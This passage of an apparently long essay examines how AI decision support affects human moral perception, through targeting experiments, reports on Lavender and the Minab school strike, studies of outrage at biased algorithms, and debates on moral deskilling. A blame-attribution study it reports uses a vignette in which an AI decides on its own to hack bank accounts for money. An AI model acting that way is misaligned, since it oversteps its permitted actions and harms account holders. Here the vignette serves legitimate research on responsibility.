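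## Machine advice in decisions to kill

In most of the delegation experiments, a person told a machine what to do. Armies often use AI the other way round, with software proposing a target and an officer approving or rejecting it. This is decision support, like the caseworker's fraud score, but the person affected may be killed within the hour. An officer who approves a wrong target has wrongly deferred to the software, but whether her moral perception failed depends on why she deferred.

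### Two reasons to defer

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned pilots and control-room operators. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews it together with research on complacency, the related problem of checking an automated system too rarely. People become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong recommendation. Experts are prone to both complacency and bias, and neither practice nor instructions reliably help. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of this to attention. An operator who trusts a system looks less at the raw data, and sometimes fails to take in a reading that contradicts the system even while looking at it.

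"Attention" here means attention to instruments, which differs from Murdoch's attention to a person. An officer could study every image closely without caring who is in the building. Another could barely glance at the images because she is anxious to spare civilians and thinks the software recognises them better than she does.

An officer may defer to a machine because she thinks it knows more, or because its verdict has stopped her thinking about the people at stake. Her moral perception has failed only in the second case. The two explanations predict different behaviour. If she defers because the machine seems to know more, she would do so mostly when she is unsure of herself and the machine seems competent, and she would still take more care when a mistake would kill an innocent person. If she has stopped thinking about the people, her decision would hardly depend on who might die.

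### Random advice in a simulated drone war

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments. In the first, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. In the second, 423 American adults worked online with one of three virtual robots. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation caused by a drone strike. The researchers also told them that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so they could not treat never firing as a safe choice.

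In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, marked with one symbol for enemies or another for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before either firing a missile or withdrawing. The robot had warned that it could be wrong, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right.

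| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time. When it disagreed, the online group's final answers were less accurate than chance.

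Most of the evidence suggests that people deferred because they thought the robot knew more. Those who rated it more intelligent deferred more often. The online participants rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. People who changed their answer had also been less confident in it (about 50 on a 100-point scale, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs).

Given those beliefs, it is sensible for participants to change their answers when the robot disagrees. Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time, thinks the robot is right 80% of the time, and assumes that her mistakes and the robot's are independent. Whenever they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the robot is about 68%. If she cares about the civilians, she should change her answer. Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants might have become suspicious of a robot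 that disagreed with them half the time. But a robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with her in about 41% of rounds, and she could hardly have noticed the difference between five disagreements in 12 rounds and six.

Participants also still cared who was in the building. In both experiments, they were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is hard to explain if the robot's verdict had made them stop thinking about the victims. However, all groups had seen pictures of children shortly before, so the experiments can't show whether people would be equally careful in routine work without that reminder.

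The experiments also can't show whether this excessive trust is specific to machines, because no participant had a human advisor. Making the robot more human-like had only a small effect. Online participants changed their answer in 65% of disagreements with a machine that communicated by text box during the task, and in 68–69% with robots that talked to them. Participants had to remember a symbol, and the people who would supposedly die never appeared on the screen, so the task tests trust in a machine better than it tests attention to a person.

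### Cadets who changed their minds twice

A robot that labels a target "enemy" is making a factual claim, whereas *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about whose lives should count for more. For three months, 62 US military cadets took part in command-and-control exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options.

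| Option | Soldiers | Civilians | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most die | Most live | 6 million |
| 3 | Losses balanced | Losses balanced | 5 million |
| 4 | Most live | Most die | 5 million |
| 5 | All live | All die | 4 million |

Each cadet chose an option, then read the assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured option 5, and chose again. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet chose a third time.

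After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) shifted towards sacrificing civilians. The rate was 49% with the robot and 48% with the human, but the human group was so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. The median choice went from option 2 to option 3 and back. Every cadet received advice, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answer just from being asked again.

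The cadets' written explanations suggest that they still had the civilians in mind when they shifted. One moved only part of the way because killing civilians alone "would make me a monster". At either stage, at most 8% of explanations amounted to saying that the cadet was just following the assistant. About a third of cadets mentioned protecting civilians after the first recommendation, and 57% did so after the second. The advice apparently changed which consideration was foremost in their minds, with the second recommendation drawing their attention to the civilians. By the end, about a third of the cadets were protecting civilians more than at the start, and only one was protecting them less. But all received the two recommendations in the same order, and the opposite order might have left them less protective.

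What people say about machines is a poor guide to how much machines influence them. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and others made similar remarks, yet the robot changed as many minds as the human did. But people don't accept just any advice from a machine. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on teams of humans and AI, describes military simulations in which people lost trust in an AI after it harmed civilians. This suggests that working with a machine doesn't generally make people stop caring about civilians.

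### Advice that nobody should trust

If people defer to a machine because its advice seems better informed than their own judgement, they should stop when they have reason to think otherwise. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in three preregistered experiments with 1,593 Americans (*Zombies in the Loop?*, 2022). Participants had to favour a friend or a stranger when filling a job, giving someone a place on a kidney waiting list or choosing which of two suspicious firms to raid. Most of the scenarios did not directly put anyone's life at risk. Before participants decided, an advisor told them whether favouring the friend was ethically acceptable.

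| Advisor | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 34% | 20% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% |

Participants ignored advice from the convicted criminal but not from the algorithm that imitated such people. They seem to have trusted the algorithm because it was an algorithm, regardless of what it had learned from. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers tested the algorithm first and the human criminal later, with different participants, and the second group contained many more men. The result held when they adjusted for sex and age. About three quarters of participants thought they would have made the same decision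 without advice, but more than half thought most other people would not have.

A later experiment suggests a third reason to defer. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people about a version of the trolley dilemma in which the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a bridge. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The researchers removed the argument from half of the texts.

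| Advice | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought pushing was right when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source made a reliable difference. Krügel and colleagues infer that people find a dilemma distressing and welcome any advice that gets them out of it. If so, they must first have felt the pull of both sides, so their moral perception was working when they turned to the advice. The experiment did not measure whether they went on thinking about the stranger after they had their answer.

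People may also take a machine's moral advice simply because it seems good. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 187 people, including scholars and clergy, to compare GPT-4's answers to readers' dilemmas with those of the New York Times ethics columnist. The participants rated the two as about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose.

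Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that an AI that gave reasons swayed people's moral judgments about as much as a human majority did, while an AI that gave none swayed them less. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. Some answered alone. Others first heard the answers of six actors on a video call, of an AI that only stated its choice, or of an AI that added a sentence or two of moral philosophy. The AI's answers were in fact recordings in a synthetic voice, played by a hidden assistant. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard were chosen to go against what most people find acceptable.

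In the group with the actors, 56% of participants' spoken answers differed from what they wrote on their private forms, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. People apparently went along with the human majority to avoid embarrassment while keeping their own view. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's actual views. This is plausible, but people the AI didn't influence would also say and write the same thing. The paper's conformity score is also hard to interpret, because it counts closeness to the control group's answers as conformity even though the planted answers were meant to contradict the control group's.

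If the conclusion is right, an AI's advice with reasons could be more dangerous for an officer than an order from a colleague. She might obey the colleague but remain privately horrified, and that horror might make her object next time. A well-phrased justification from an AI could remove that horror. One participant said they had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that the situation was ambiguous. But noticing a real ambiguity improves moral perception, so it matters whether the AI's reasons are good.

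### Seconds per target in Gaza

Holbrook and colleagues mention reports that Israel uses AI to select suspected militants for bombing in densely populated areas. The best-known account is by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote about a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some described spending about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that he was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 people on the list would have been wrongly marked. Abraham's sources also said that, early in the war, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

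The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts examine each target independently and that the military does not strike when it expects excessive civilian harm.

If the officers' account is accurate, they spend 20 seconds approving a name, which is too little time to find out who else lives in the building or to notice whether the name is a mistake. They also see almost nothing that could trouble them, unlike drone crews who watch people for days and may later suffer for what they did.

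The limits on civilian deaths are a different kind of evidence, because a commander who permits 15 deaths per strike has noticed that civilians will be in the building. He has decided how little their lives matter, and he doesn't need software to do that. But once he has set the limit, the officers below him can apply it without considering any particular person, much as a caseworker can apply a threshold of 75 without opening the file.

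One of the officers told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness had made things easier. This is close to a first-hand account of weakened concern, but it is also a reason to use the machine, because a grieving soldier may hate the people in front of him. Abraham's sources were few, anonymous and willing to talk to a critical magazine, and nobody has compared their decisions with those of similar officers who worked without the system. His report therefore can't establish whether Lavender made them care less or let them act faster on a lack of concern they already had.

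### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation.

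US forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps them find and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at the same time, so we can't infer from it how long anyone looked at the school.

Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI were to blame for a strike on an Iranian school, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan's headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not published the review. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, and Newsweek reported that officials spoke of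 ignored warnings. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Official investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN later found that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali's (2026) *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* reports that members of Congress demanded the results in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Until it does, the public account depends largely on officials who may have reasons to blame the software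 or one another.

The reported causes have different implications for moral perception. If the planners had only old images with no sign of a school, even a conscientious officer could have failed to see that children were at risk. Her concern for children would have helped only if it had led her to ask how old the images were. If someone warned the planners about the school and they went ahead anyway, they either did not take in the warning or gave it too little weight. That would be a failure of moral perception, but impatience or pressure from above could explain it as well as trust in Maven could.

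Erfan writes that the staffing cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians. This is a change in the institution, not evidence that any remaining officer became less perceptive. Reliance on AI may have made such cuts seem acceptable, but nobody has shown that it caused them.

Militaries also made this kind of mistake before they had such software. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building and military databases still showed the embassy at its old address. The Minab case is not evidence that human analysts with the same old images would have spared the school. But they would have needed longer for each target, and someone might have used that time to look for a newer image.

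Even the companies involved may not know what their software contributed. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Bauman's account of split tasks would suggest that an engineer who never learns which buildings her work helped to select has little chance of noticing the people inside them.

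### Moral restraint and civilian deaths

The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks debates about military AI focus too much on legal compliance. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she traces "responsibility" to a Latin word for pledging something in return. She argues that being responsible means answering to other people, which requires seeing the people affected by force as humans, "not as abstract recipients of violence or datapoints". An officer could therefore meet every legal requirement and still not relate to her victims in the way responsibility requires.

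Schwarz had developed the worry about restraint with Neil Renic in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), which concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Defenders of such weapons praise them for killing without passion. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst atrocities in history were dispassionate and systematic. They argue that autonomous killing removes restraints on violence by encouraging people to devalue those they target and by weakening the moral agency of those who kill.

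Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, fits Schwarz's argument well. The experiments fit it less well, since Holbrook's participants were reluctant to reclassify a civilian as an enemy and Tossell's cadets readily returned to protecting civilians. But Schwarz describes what happens to people and armies over years of such work, and no experiment has followed officers for that long. Tossell's cadets spent three months with their assistants, but the researchers did not compare the cadets' concern for civilians before and after.

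The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could make war less cruel. In his view, a robot can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it has no life to protect, and it does not take revenge. One of his examples is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's system correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending to attack. The passengers might have lived if the crew had trusted the system more. Holbrook and colleagues accept that AI advice could save lives where it is more accurate than people, and their warning concerns cases where it is not.

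Arkin's argument is about how well each decision turns out, whereas Schwarz's is also about how many such decisions armies will make. Both could be right. Suppose software halves the number of civilians killed in an average strike, but makes targets so easy to find that an army carries out three times as many strikes. Civilian deaths then rise by half, even though officers can truthfully say that their strikes are more precise than before. If the army instead carries out the same number of strikes and uses the time it saves to check who is in each building, the software could save many lives.

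## How blame and outrage change when an algorithm is involved

Officials often learn what harm they have done because somebody gets angry. When a claimant calls the benefits office about a suspended payment, the caseworker has to reopen his file and may notice this time that he has two children. If he goes to a newspaper, her manager may have to read the file too. But if everyone, including the claimant, blames the computer, nobody in the office has to look at his case again, and the next claimant may be treated no better.

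Weaker reactions to algorithms could therefore indirectly weaken moral perception. Many experiments have tested whether people react less strongly when an algorithm is involved, but hardly any have tested whether decision-makers then pay less attention to the people they affect. Bartling and Fischbacher's game comes closest, but the threat of punishment mainly led players to hand the choice to someone else, which let them avoid blame without having to care about the receivers.

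### Less outrage at biased software

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies with more than 3,900 participants on what they call the "algorithmic outrage deficit". They based their scenario on hiring software Amazon developed that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the software and says it never used it. In the first study, 240 Americans read about either a human resources specialist or an algorithm that rated CVs from one to five stars and discriminated against women. Later studies included a sample meant to represent the UK population and employees of Norwegian technology firms.

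People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. Companies also got less praise when an algorithm, rather than their employees, reduced gender inequality.

Bigman and colleagues attribute the weaker outrage at algorithms to the motives people perceive. A recruiter who keeps turning down qualified women looks prejudiced, but people doubt that software can dislike women. The algorithm's scale was a reason to expect more outrage, since it can reject thousands of applicants where a recruiter might reject hundreds.

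People can reasonably be less angry at software than at a sexist recruiter, since rejecting a woman out of contempt is arguably worse than rejecting her because of a faulty statistical rule. But she loses the same job either way, and the company chose how to screen her, so the weaker outrage is no reason to excuse the company.

The deficit also appeared in lending. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder with 310 participants, mostly students in Switzerland. They read about a bank where an employee or an AI gave lower ratings to applicants with foreign-sounding names, and felt less outrage at the AI than at the employee. Half of them also read that the AI had learned from decades of data from a time when people with migration backgrounds earned less. This explanation reduced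 their anger further. Regulators want banks to explain automated decisions so that the public can hold them to account, but an explanation like this one gives a cause without identifying anyone to blame.

People seem to find decisions by software less personal in other settings too. Consumers were more tolerant of prices based on age or gender when an algorithm had set them, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024). Alix Barasch, one of the researchers, said people see algorithmic pricing as "just math, not personal".

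Some evidence about motives points the other way. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reported four studies in which 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. If people come to expect sexist software, the outrage deficit could shrink or reverse.

The deficit may also be smaller among the people a decision affects. Esch, Fares and colleagues (*AI-Based Decision Making*, 2026) studied how universities allocate topics to students and found that perceptions depended on how favourable the result was, not on who had decided. A claimant who can't pay his rent may be as furious about an algorithm's score as about a caseworker's opinion, but the office may not respond unless people who aren't affected are outraged too.

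### Escaping punishment through a machine

In the studies on discrimination, participants mostly judged invented companies. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) instead let people reward or punish each other with real money. At a German university, 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether to use their own answers or a delegate's to decide another participant's bonus. A computer drew one of those ten answers at random and paid the bonus only if it was correct. The delegate was a fellow participant for 76 people and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room.

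Before learning what had happened, each recipient said how much they would add to or take from the decider's pay, up to 40 units (€4), in every possible case.

| Available delegate | Result | Average reward for using own answers | Average reward for delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Correct | 20.28 | 20.94 |
| Machine | Correct | 23.78 | 27.00 |
| Person | Wrong | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Machine | Wrong | 8.53 | 12.96 |

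After a wrong answer, deciders who had delegated to a machine earned 4.43 units (44 cents) more than if they had made the mistake themselves. Those who had delegated to a person earned only 0.97 units more. Feier and colleagues conclude that people escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, although deciders who answered wrongly themselves still received a small reward on average.

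The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Only the gain from using a machine was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that it differs from the gain from using a person. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

Deciders did not seem to delegate to avoid blame. About 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. People who thought they had made many mistakes were the most likely to delegate, apparently because they wanted the recipient to get the bonus. Feier and colleagues worry that companies could still exploit the leniency once they know about it.

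### Lower pay without complaint

Employers could also benefit if workers resent an algorithm less than a boss. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 experienced players each made three ten-minute attempts to craft an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated them as a beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents). The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of four kinds of manager.

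| Manager | Average pay per attempt | Fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human with an AI recommendation | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| AI based on human-defined rules | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI based on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Both lower |

The rule-based AI cut pay by about 40% without making workers feel less fairly treated or less motivated. Workers whose human managers rated them lower than they had rated themselves thought the rating unfair, but under the rule-based AI, their sense of fairness depended much less on this comparison. Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation", because workers' resentment normally limits how badly employers can treat them.

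Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Human managers rated 46% of attempts as advanced, while the rule-based AI rated 1% as advanced and 88% as intermediate. Since 61% of workers considered themselves intermediate, many got the rating they expected. They also couldn't talk to each other, so they had no way to learn that people with human managers earned more, whereas in a real warehouse somebody would probably compare pay.

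Workers' tolerance also had limits, as became clear when the second AI cut pay by 60%. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026) similarly reports that employees thought rewards were shared less fairly when an algorithmic manager broke a transactional promise than when it broke a relational one.

When a human manager used the AI's recommendations, a disappointing rating felt about as unfair as it did when a human manager decided alone. The weaker reaction may therefore occur mainly when an algorithm makes the decision, rather than when it advises a person. A claimant who knows that a caseworker suspended his payment may resent it just as much if she relied on an algorithm's score.

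### Anger at the machine itself

Where people do get angry, they may direct their anger at the software. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose AI assistant gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points above the active assistant. When no crash occurred, they gave the driver and the active assistant about equal credit.

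Participants described the AI assistant as a mere tool, yet they gave it some responsibility. In a follow-up with 194 people, participants did not rate a warning system without AI as more responsible when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that only AI shares responsibility with the driver. But the driver's rating also fell in the follow-up, by 17 points, although the drop was not statistically significant in their main model. The AI label clearly changed how people judged the device, but it is less clear that it changed how far they excused the driver.

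*Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, by Eng and Yam, describes a series of experiments in which participants could punish human or machine wrongdoers. According to Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, the more than 6,000 participants gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. This need not contradict the outrage deficit, because an insulting offer is unfair whatever the motive behind it, while discrimination looks much worse to people who suspect prejudice.

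People did not consistently feel the same sense of justice after punishing a machine as after punishing a person. They were more satisfied if the machine then sounded hurt or promised fairer offers. A company could easily program such a response, which might calm customers without anyone at the company learning what had happened to them. It therefore matters for moral perception whether a human who can address the cause of people's anger learns about it.

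### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can justly be blamed for a harm. He reasoned that people deserve blame only for what they can sufficiently control, but the makers and users of a learning system can't fully predict or control what it will do, and blaming the system itself makes little sense. Critics reply that someone chose to deploy the system and can be held responsible for that choice.

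The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried that the nearest human worker takes the blame for failures they could barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Matthias's argument is about who deserves blame, and Elish's is about who receives it. An organisation can claim there is a responsibility gap to excuse people who could have prevented the harm. A moral crumple zone has the opposite effect, leading the public to condemn someone who could not have prevented it.

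Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people assign blame in a case philosophers use to illustrate the responsibility gap. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. Some of the 307 participants in the US, Japan and Germany read about a human pilot, and others read about an autonomous AI pilot. People held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The total responsibility they assigned to the pilot and the general was about the same in both versions.

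Kneer and Christen see this as consistent with Feier's experiment because the general was still blamed less than a human pilot, but that comparison is between people in different roles. A general who sent a machine was blamed more than one who sent a human, whereas Feier's deciders fared better with a machine. One plausible reason is that sending out an unpredictable weapon seems reckless in itself, unlike using an algorithm that solves puzzles as well as people do.

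Blame also depends on who chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people read about an AI that hacked bank accounts to make money and rated how much blame the user and the AI deserved.

| Who chose what | Blame for the user (0–100) | Blame for the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
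| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

A manager who tells software to cut overpayments by 5% resembles the user in the second row, so she is likely to escape much of the blame if the software suspends the wrong people, even though she set the target. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people saw the user as less of a cause when the story mentioned the AI's developer.

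A caseworker who clicks "confirm" is more exposed to blame, because she approves a particular suspension and her name is on the file. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. Participants in a study by Nyilasy and colleagues likewise gave a bank employee a larger share of responsibility when the employee worked alongside an AI than alongside a colleague.

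Both errors can occur in one case, because they concern different people. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame, but Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Feier and colleagues recount that some Arizonans, meanwhile, attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with Herzberg's death.

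In the benefits office, the caseworker may similarly take the blame for a wrongful suspension while the manager who set the threshold of 75 hears nothing about it. The manager then has no reason to think about claimants when she next sets a threshold. The caseworker has a reason to be careful, but she may spend her time documenting that she followed the score instead of phoning the claimant.

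## The debate over moral deskilling

A caseworker who spends most of her time documenting that she followed a fraud score gets little practice at working out how suspending benefits would affect a claimant. Philosophers who fear moral deskilling expect her to be worse at this after some years, even if she stops using the score. They base this mostly on how people acquire moral skills.

### Vallor's argument

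The word "deskilling" comes from the sociology of work. Harry Braverman argued in 1974 that machines and new management methods had taken craft knowledge away from workers such as machinists. The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea to morality. She wrote first about soldiers, in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), and then about weapons, new media and social robots, in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

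1. People acquire moral skills only by practising them repeatedly, with good models to learn from and feedback on their mistakes.
2. Practice requires occasions, meaning real situations in which someone has to make the judgment.
3. Automation removes many of these occasions.
4. People who work with such machines will therefore lose moral skills or never acquire them.
5. Virtue requires moral skill, so virtue will weaken too.

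The last step follows Aristotle. An honest person knows whom to tell the truth, when, and how much of it. Someone could know all this and still lie, so skill is not enough for virtue. But without that skill, even a well-meaning person will often get things wrong.

Vallor thinks keeping a human in charge does not solve the problem. A soldier who can veto a weapon's choice of target may have a fraction of a second to do so, or may have to supervise hundreds of drones at once. She would also need experience making such decisions to know when to overrule the machine, and she can't get it if machines make them all. Similarly, if software in a benefits office has decided every suspension for ten years, the official who hears appeals may never have decided one. Vallor doubts that ethics courses or simulators could replace real practice, though she cites no evidence about simulators.

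Her argument doesn't depend on machines making worse decisions. She thinks something valuable would disappear even if robots made fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers, much as people would regret the loss of handicraft even if factories made equally good furniture. But a claimant has good reason to prefer the software if it treats him more fairly than the caseworker did, regardless of how it affects the caseworker's character.

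Vallor says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question that depends on how people use it, and notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. Armies could use AI to tell soldiers about morally important features of a battlefield, or to show them how their past decisions compare with norms of restraint. In her later paper, Vallor describes the possibilities for such moral "upskilling" as rich but mostly unrealised, because market and cultural forces don't favour them. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, is more pessimistic and expects soldiers with autonomous weapons to slack off and gradually lose virtues they would normally acquire through repetition on the job.

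### Noticing as a practised skill

If Vallor is right, moral perception is probably the skill most at risk. A caseworker can learn the eligibility rules from a manual, but she has to hear claimants explain themselves to learn that two late reports of income may mean an employer who pays late. The Australian National University's research plan, *TWCF Project Description*, similarly says that moral judgment plausibly requires sensitivity to morally relevant properties, which people are unlikely to have without a lot of relevant experience. The plan also mentions the opposing view that people might acquire skill in moral judgment purely by thinking. That seems less plausible for perception than for judgment, because people can only reason about what they have already noticed.

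Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, treat attention as a moral skill. They say it can go wrong in four ways, which they illustrate with a woman swimming laps while a child struggles in shallow water. She may not notice the child, or she may be too absorbed in her lap time to respond quickly. She may have to force herself to concentrate when the sight should have held her attention. Or she may pay attention only because she is the babysitter and fears a lawsuit. Attention can matter even when it does not affect the outcome. A babysitter who stares at her phone all evening is negligent even if the child puts herself to bed and sleeps soundly.

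People develop this skill much as a bicycle mechanic learns to see that a gear's worn teeth will make the chain skip. A child may stare at someone in a wheelchair, but most adults have learned from other people's irritation or appreciation how to look without staring. A caseworker who never telephones claimants can't learn from their reactions in this way.

Schuster and Lazar write mainly about recommender systems, software that chooses which posts and videos people see online. These systems promote whatever keeps users engaged, which may not be what deserves their attention. But Schuster and Lazar think even perfect recommendations would be a problem. Someone who thinks of her depressed friend only when the friend's posts appear in her feed is not paying attention for her own reasons, and may forget the friend when the posts stop. The same worry would apply to software that displayed "two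 children, rent due Friday" beside a claimant's fraud score, although the claimant would surely rather the caseworker noticed his children for the wrong reason than not at all.

Schuster and Lazar's evidence that reliance on such systems weakens the skill is thin. People in partly self-driving cars tend to stop watching the road closely enough to intervene. Heavy media multitaskers are more easily distracted than others, but that may be because distractible people multitask more. Schuster and Lazar concede that their evidence is indirect and correlational, and note that the big platforms don't let independent researchers run the experiments that could settle the question.

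They also concede that moral skills may not transfer well from one setting to another. A good parent, for example, may fail to attend properly to poor children begging in a foreign railway station. This helps Vallor's case in one way, because a caseworker could stop noticing claimants' needs while remaining a perceptive friend. But it makes it less likely that an evening of scrolling would affect how the caseworker treats claimants the next morning.

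### From agents to patients

Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, worries less about people losing skill than about them ceasing to act. Philosophers call someone a moral agent if they can take responsibility for what they do, and a moral patient if others can harm or benefit them. Adults are both, but Danaher thinks automation will make them act less as agents, and he compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. He expects this at work, where machines replace people; in government, where algorithms apply the rules; and in private life, where apps increasingly choose people's partners and exercise routines.

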